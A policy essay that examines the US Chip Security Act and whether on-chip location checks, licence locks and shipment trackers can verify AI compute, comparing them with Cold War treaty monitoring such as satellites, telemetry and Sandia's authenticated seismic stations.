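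By November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders then agreed to put it in the final defence package. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package and the president has to sign it, but the Act will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

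The original version of the Act required a security mechanism on each advanced chip before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The most detailed recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defence bill on 28 June. Negotiators have revised the Act since then, but people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the changes were minimal.

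Under the June text, Commerce would study the possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days. Within a year of enactment, it would have to require exported data-centre AI chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern". That term covers China and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus any that Commerce adds.

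News reports often describe the Act as a chip-tracking law, but three quite different methods would count, and Commerce could approve others:

| Method | What it involves | How a host government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Someone counts the chips at the approved site at intervals | Refuse entry |
| Company attestation | A company that controls the chips certifies that it can account for all of them | Take control of the site |
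| Location check | The chip answers a trusted server, which times the reply | Block the messages |

(A company attestation here is a statement by people, not a report that a chip signs with its device key.)

Commerce could therefore carry out the Act without putting anything new on a chip. The March version required chips to have mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Huizenga amendment instead ties the duty to Commerce's recommendations, so the result depends more on what officials choose. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". Unless audits come at random or at very short notice, a smuggler can have the chips in place when the auditors arrive.

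Supporters of the Chip Security Act overstate what it says about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Act therefore does not require a kill switch, but it does not prohibit one either, and the same list leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. A Chinese official would notice the difference, especially since one of the Act's sponsors, Bill Foster, already plans a separate bill on operating licences.

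The same clause keeps the Act from ordering location features that need physical changes to hardware, so its first requirements would not include the sealed enclosures and embedded locks described earlier. However, Commerce would have to assess stronger protections within two years and could require them up to two years after that, which would be as late as December 2030 if the Act becomes law in December 2026. The assessment must also estimate what it would cost someone to defeat the protections "at-scale". The earlier argument about breaking one chip and breaking thousands lacks that figure, so the study could help treaty negotiators even if Commerce requires nothing more.

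### Smuggling, sales and suspicion

Supporters want the Act mainly because chips are getting past the present controls. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which advanced the Act, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that their chips will not reach the Chinese military. Pressure has also grown because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer that US authorities are investigating over suspected smuggling to China. Commerce put it on a list of restricted companies in November. Megaspeed maintains that it complies with export law, Infobae reports.

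The agency that enforces the controls is also small. Transformer describes the agency's resources as so limited that stopping smugglers has been almost impossible. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the agency would need ten more full-time-equivalent employees, at a cost of $12 million (the price of 400 H100s) up to 2031.

Some smuggling evidence is weaker support for the Act than it seems. CSIS mentions allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Location checks on exported American chips would not catch a buyer who buys directly from the factory, and the requirement in the June text does not cover companies that only manufacture chips.

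Honest owners might also gain. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a location report lets an owner prove that it has not passed its chips on, which could make it easier to comply with export rules. An earlier draft on the House Rules Committee site promised more international partners "streamlined and larger shipments" in return for the mechanisms. Under the June text, Commerce would only recommend whether export rules could be more flexible for chips with these mechanisms. For a country such as Malaysia, easier access to chips could well be worth the loss of privacy.

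The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But the company now requires some foreign cloud providers to use its own location software, so the claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to maintain. Nvidia also argued in October that the diversion that authorities and the press had found was "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing computing capacity, Infobae reports. If that is right, the Act would do little to slow China. But the known cases could easily understate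 the amount of diversion, since the Act is meant to fix poor detection.

The security objection is stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. An attacker who took over a kill switch could disable every chip that obeyed it. Taking over a location check might let the attacker learn where the chips are or falsify their positions, but not disable them unless the new code had a flaw that gave wider control of the chips. The June text allows for this concern by requiring Commerce to study whether stronger protections would introduce vulnerabilities.

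Lost sales are a more serious problem, but mostly outside China. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was already near zero in August, according to The Standard, so the Act can hardly reduce it. But buyers in other countries could choose Chinese chips that don't report to Washington. Congress evidently takes this possibility seriously, since the Huizenga amendment would let Commerce waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips without such mechanisms were on the market. The requirement is therefore likely to weaken as the substitutes improve.

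The Act is one-sided, and technical safeguards cannot remove the distrust this causes. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, but the Act's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. That is reasonable for an export control, since the seller is setting conditions on a sale. A treaty on the same terms would have little chance of being accepted, because a government would be telling its rival where its computing capacity is without getting the same information in return.

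### A feature that rivals agree on

When an exporter imposes a feature, all that the host gains is the chips. If two rivals agree on the feature, each also gains evidence about the other. Call the value of that evidence R. A government should then join if

G + R > q × L

In the example where domestic chips had nearly caught up, the government would accept the locked imports only if the risk of misuse was below 5%. If evidence about its rival's training runs were worth $2 billion to the government, it could accept a risk of up to 38%.

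R is large only if the arrangement is reciprocal. American chips in American data centres and Huawei's chips in China would need the same features. Otherwise, either side could move its secret work to domestic hardware. Reciprocity also gives each side a reason to keep reporting, since a state that blocks its own reports can expect to lose the other's. Identical rules can still have unequal effects. A state with ten times as many chips reveals more about itself through a register, while a fixed cap on training may matter more to whichever state was about to exceed it. The two sides would have to bargain over these differences, since better chips would not resolve them.

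Open designs address the fear that a reporting feature also does something else. If the verifier publishes the firmware's source code, the host's engineers can read it, compile it and check that the result has the same fingerprint as the firmware on their chips. The circuits are harder to check. Each side could let the other pick finished chips at random and take them apart. If one chip in a hundred had a hidden circuit, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but someone would still have to recognise the circuit among billions of transistors. That difficulty is a good reason to put the reporting feature on a small separate chip with a public design, like flexHEG's guarantee processor.

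Publishing the design also gives the host's laboratories a plan of the chips they might later attack. The chips could still be secure, because a sound security design relies on the secrecy of its keys. A state would probably work out the circuits eventually, and publication would let the verifier's allies find flaws before the chips were in use.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* addresses the same problem at the factory, proposing neutral verification bodies and ways to share data that protect companies' secrets, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. Its stated aim is cooperation "even among geopolitical competitors". A neutral body could examine designs that companies would not show each other, provided that the competing governments trusted its staff.

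A host will also want to limit what leaves the site. If each of the 100,000 chips sends a one-kilobyte report every hour, 2.4 gigabytes leave the data centre each day. Even if the reports contained nothing but stolen data, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take more than a year. But an encryption key is short enough to fit in a single report. The parties could fix the length and format of the reports and give the host a copy of each one. They could also choose a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, so that nobody could hide data in the choice of signature. The host might ask for one usage total per building instead of one per chip, which would reveal less about how it organises its work but make it harder for the inspectorate to trace a false total to particular chips.

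Shared control of the licence and firmware keys, described earlier, reduces q, the chance of misuse, but only if the signatories are independent of one another. The US government split the Clipper chip's keys between two of its own agencies, which gave foreign buyers little reassurance.

The verifier may learn something about the host's intentions from the host's demands in these negotiations. A government that plans to cheat wants a lock that its engineers can break, and so does an honest government that fears a foreign cut-off. The verifier could offer shared keys, which address the honest government's fear without making the lock easier to break. If the host still insists on the weaker lock, the verifier has some reason to be suspicious, although the host may simply believe that its rival knows of a flaw that the host has not found.

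## Do on-chip features amount to remote monitoring?

A verifier that could monitor a data centre from outside would not need to negotiate access with the host. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles this way, using what their treaties called "national technical means of verification". These are the usual model for remote monitoring because they gather evidence without needing the monitored state's help while doing so.

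### What the 1972 treaty protected

The phrase first appeared in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, which limited each country's missile defences. Under Article XII, each side would use its own technical means to check the other's compliance. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede them with "deliberate concealment measures". A 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles, reprinted in Aerospace Corporation (2021), has the same clauses. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent.

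None of the treaties defined national technical means. According to *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the United States did not want to reveal its more secret methods by listing them. American negotiators thought that the Soviet Union did not want to recognise US listening posts in third countries. Everyone understood that photographic satellites counted, although no treaty mentioned them. SIPRI's scale of monitoring techniques runs from such remote sensing to unlimited on-site inspection.

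The Soviet Union at first called satellite photography illegal, but dropped the objection in 1963. SIPRI suggests that this was partly because the photography was hard to stop. A state would have to physically attack a satellite to stop it taking pictures, which would be an act of aggression, much like firing on a ship in international waters.

The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001 and left six months later, as *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* recounts. The treaty's ban on interference ended too, but American satellites could keep taking pictures without Russian help.

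The ABM Treaty also limited things that a satellite could see. Each side could have no more than 100 launchers at a permitted site, and large radars had to stay within a few small areas. A cap on training runs limits something that happens indoors. A ban on concealment like the 1972 clause would not help much, because that clause did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, and data centres are already built with roofs.

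### Four tests

Four questions show how close a source of evidence comes to the satellite model:

- Can the verifier collect the signal without the host's help at the time?
- Can the host forge the signal?
- Does the signal cover equipment that the host has not declared?
- Can the host end the signal without losing anything it values?

| Source of evidence | Collected without the host's help? | Can the host forge it? | Covers undeclared equipment? | Can the host end it without loss? |
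|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging satellite | Yes | With difficulty, using decoys or camouflage | Yes, if it is visible from above | No, it would have to attack the satellite |
| Seismometer in another country | Yes | With great difficulty | Yes, if the shock is strong enough | No |
| Sealed seismic station in the host state | No | Not while the key is safe | Yes, within the station's range | Yes, apart from the suspicion this causes |
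| Chip with check-ins | No | Only with the device key or control of the firmware | No | Yes, apart from the suspicion this causes |
| Chip with a lapsing licence | No | Only with the device key or control of the firmware | No | No, unless it breaks the lock |

The satellite does well on all four tests, but it is poorly suited to monitoring AI. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the imagined data centre gives off about 140 megawatts of heat, which is hard to hide. A secret site with 3,200 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, gives off only about 4.5 megawatts and could pass for a factory.

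Heat also doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six main layers of verification. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can now train a model across many smaller sites.

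Seismometers are better suited to remote monitoring than on-chip features, because the shock from an underground explosion travels through the earth and across borders, and a government cannot block it. Heinonen's *Seismology improves situational awareness* calls seismic monitoring "nearly impossible to spoof or jam". The global test-ban network can detect events above magnitude 4 anywhere in the world.

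An authentic signal can still be hard to interpret. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) compares an explosion at the Nevada Test Site with an earthquake about 20 km from it. The same station recorded both from 180 km away. Above 20 cycles a second, only the earthquake was stronger than the background noise. One theory had predicted the opposite, that explosions would produce stronger high-frequency waves than earthquakes of similar size.

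### Seismic stations inside the tested state

Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had already worked on a monitoring device that a suspicious state would host on its own territory. A 1963 treaty had confined nuclear tests to underground sites, and a 1974 treaty limited them to 150 kilotons. To verify a complete ban, monitors would have to detect very small explosions, including ones that a state had muffled by setting them off in a cavity. Sandia's engineers thought this required stations 100 to 1,000 km apart. In a country as large as the Soviet Union, many of them would have to be inside the border.

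In the late 1970s they built the National Seismic Station, which was meant to run there unattended. It protected its data in four steps:

1. A seismometer deep in a borehole recorded the movement of the ground.
2. A circuit beside it combined each second of data with a secret key and computed a short authentication word.
3. The station sent out the data, unencrypted, together with the word.
4. The verifier used the same key to repeat the calculation and compared the results.

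The equipment destroyed its keys if anyone tried to raise it from the borehole. The station also changed keys automatically and stored enough for several years. Two 2,000-litre propane tanks powered it for about a year, so it did not depend on the host's electricity.

The seismic station closely resembled a chip with a device key, including in how the host was treated. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, wanted the host to be able to check that messages leaving its territory contained only seismic data, without being able to forge any. The term "host" also comes from this work, according to *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985).

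With a single secret key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one, so the verifier had to withhold each key from the host until after the exchange, and the host had to trust the verifier until then. Modern digital signatures use two linked keys, so the host can have the checking key from the start. It can then read and check every message before forwarding it, but cannot forge one.

Simmons also showed how the verifier could cheat. In some signature schemes, the same message has many valid signatures, and the choice among them can carry hidden information. If the message is n bits long, the two schemes he studied transmit 3n bits:

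3n = n (message) + n (authentication) + n (unused)

A sender and receiver who share an extra secret can fill a signature's n unused bits with a hidden message as long as the open one. The host sees a valid signature and has no practical way to detect the hidden message. An honest host may therefore want to hold and examine every outgoing message.

J. M. Pollard found a way to break one of the two schemes in the week after Simmons presented the paper. A claim that the host cannot forge a signal also depends on the mathematics being sound, and a station sealed in a borehole would be awkward to update.

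By 1988 Simmons thought he had a complete solution. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, he proposed joining two or more authentication channels, each supplied by a different party. Each party has to trust only the channel it supplied, and nobody can forge a message undetected unless all the parties conspire. An AI treaty could do the same by having components from the verifier, the host and a neutral state each sign every report, so that the host could not credibly claim that the verifier had invented the evidence.

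An inspectorate could publish a report with three signatures and let any government check them. This would be an advantage over satellites. Baker and colleagues list as one drawback of national intelligence that it is harder for third parties to verify. The United States did not admit until 1978 that its satellites were photographing Soviet territory.

But Simmons's solution covers only deception by manipulating data, such as forging, altering or resending it. A host that cuts the cable deceives nobody.

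The designers of the test-ban network adopted much of this approach. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia paper, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations, which lets many states check the data without enabling any of them to forge it. *Putting the CTBT into practice* confirms that the network authenticates data at the source. Sandia's later sensors for monitoring stored items also number every message and destroy the private key if they detect tampering (Brotz 2019, *CoCIM Data Authentication*). If message 412 follows message 409, the verifier knows that two messages are missing but not what they contained.

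The Russian stations that stopped transmitting in August 2019 were part of this network, and authentication could not keep them transmitting. Because many stations have overlapping coverage, those in neighbouring countries can still record a large explosion, and only smaller or muffled ones may escape notice. But if a chip stops reporting, no station in another country has even a weaker record of its calculations.

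The seismic station also has much wider coverage. The ground carries shocks to it from both declared and secret test sites, whereas a chip measures only the computations it runs.

### Is a chip a foreign sensor?

The case for counting on-chip verification as remote monitoring goes roughly like this:

1. Remote monitoring is valuable because the verifier does not have to take the host's word for anything.
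2. A chip with a secret key and intact firmware measures its own work and signs the result, which the host cannot alter.
3. The verifier therefore does not have to take the host's word for what the chip reports.
4. The chip is therefore a remote monitoring device that happens to be in the host's building.

The third step is right about reports that arrive, provided that the key and firmware are intact. But the conclusion does not follow. A satellite is valuable both because its users do not have to believe the host and because its pictures arrive whether or not the host wants them to. On-chip reports lack the second advantage, since a host that cannot forge them can still withhold them.

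A defender of the argument could reply that national technical means also depended on some restraint. The superpowers would not have needed to ban interference if it had been impossible. During a test, a missile transmits measurements, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground, and a rival with suitable antennas can pick them up. The superpowers accepted this method of monitoring even though the monitored state could stop it quite easily. The 1979 SALT II treaty prohibited deliberate denial of telemetry where it would impede verification. If intercepting telemetry counted as national technical means, perhaps receiving a chip's report should as well.

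The comparison is good but does little to support the argument, because telemetry was where monitoring by national technical means broke down. A state can block telemetry monitoring without shooting down a satellite, by encrypting the signal with a random key that it uses only once. No computer can recover the original without the key. The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s. SALT II banned only encryption that impeded verification, so the two sides could dispute what counted, and in 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule. A chip's report is at least as easy to stop, so on-chip verification is closer to telemetry interception, the weakest of the national technical means, than to photography.

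A treaty could still make blocking check-ins a breach, but that would protect the signal only while the host wanted to keep the agreement. SIPRI warns that when states no longer see a common interest in a treaty, co-operative measures are the "first casualties". Scher and Thiergart expect AI verification to need some participation from the countries it monitors. The guarded network taps that Cankaya proposes also need it.

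An on-chip sensor differs from a seismic station in that it is part of the equipment the host wants to use. A host can fill a seismic station's borehole with concrete without losing anything it needs for a nuclear test, but it cannot train a model if it throws away its AI chips. The host therefore has more reason to break into the on-chip sensor, but the verifier can also make the chip's operation depend on continued reporting.

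### Getting the signal out

Giving the chips their own connection would make them more like satellites. Sandia planned for its seismic stations to transmit by satellite, and a data centre could have a rooftop antenna that bypassed the local network. To block the signals, the host would then have to cut a cable or cover the antenna, which is harder to pass off as a network fault than a firewall change. Doing so would still be easy, because the host controls the building and the chips are in metal racks, so their signals need a cable to reach the roof.

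A hidden transmitter might work for longer, because the host would not know to block it. But it would be the kind of backdoor that China's regulator questioned Nvidia about, and a host that found one in an imported chip would have good reason to remove the chips. Simmons's approach of letting the host read every message makes the equipment acceptable, but it also gives the host the chance to stop the messages. A design that took away that chance would make the chips harder to sell.

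The verifier can partly solve the channel problem by using chips that need a licence renewed over the connection. A host that cuts the connection arouses suspicion, and it also loses the use of these chips once the last allowance runs out. If the $3 billion of chips in the imagined data centre have a useful life of five years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million, not counting the services the country loses. That could well persuade a government to keep the connection open during an ordinary dispute.

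A penalty is still different from an observation, because a host that accepts the penalty can withhold information from the verifier. A satellite operator can keep photographing a country without its cooperation.

On-chip features come closest to remote monitoring when they let the inspectorate calculate an upper limit on hidden work from the licences it has signed, since this needs no message from the host. But the inspectorate infers this limit from the design of the lock and does not measure any work. If the host breaks the lock, the recorded limit stays the same and the inspectorate receives no alert. The calculation also omits every chip that never had a lock.

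### Trackers hidden in shipments

Another kind of device needs no consent. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of servers with AI chips that they considered at high risk of illegal diversion to China. Unlike a location check, such a tracker is a separate device that does not involve the chip or its owner's network.

Trackers in a small share of servers could expose a large diversion. Suppose an exporter ships 12,500 eight-chip servers and investigators put trackers in a random 1% of them. If smugglers divert 400 servers (3,200 chips), the chance that they take at least one tracker is about 98%. If they search the servers and have a 90% chance of finding each tracker, the chance that they miss at least one falls to 33%. Smugglers who find a tracker can also leave it in a warehouse in Singapore, which would mislead investigators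 about where the chips are without anyone forging a signature.

A tracker can lead investigators to an undeclared warehouse, so trackers pass the test that chips fail most clearly. But a tracker shows only where a server is, not what it computes, and it stops showing even that if someone unpacks the server and throws the tracker away with the box.

Secrecy also makes the method awkward to use under a treaty. A government's own investigators may hide trackers in suspicious exports, but an international inspectorate that did so would lose the host's trust when someone found one. Trackers are therefore more useful for enforcing export controls, or for a rival's intelligence service, which could pass on what it learned.

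### The verdict for each form of non-cooperation

Chips with check-ins do not provide remote monitoring when the host refuses to cooperate, because the signal stops as soon as the host blocks it. A lapsed licence doesn't restore the signal, but it still limits the work the listed chips can do and gives the host a reason to reconnect.

Covert tampering leaves the communication channel open, because a host that wants to seem compliant cannot block the chips' messages. If the keys and firmware withstand its engineers, the chips can serve as remote monitors for as long as the host keeps up appearances. They may even do this better than a satellite, since they measure computation directly. If the protections fail, the host can send whatever it likes, and the verifier needs evidence that the host does not control. For example, reports that all 100,000 chips were idle would be hard to believe if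 an infrared satellite showed the building giving off 140 megawatts. The test-ban treaty similarly lets states use data from their own technical means alongside data from its monitoring network.

In an open takeover, on-chip features provide no remote monitoring. The host has stopped the reports or can forge them, and once it has broken the locks, the inspectorate's upper limit is wrong. The satellite could still show that the building was hot, but not whether the chips were training a model or running weather forecasts.
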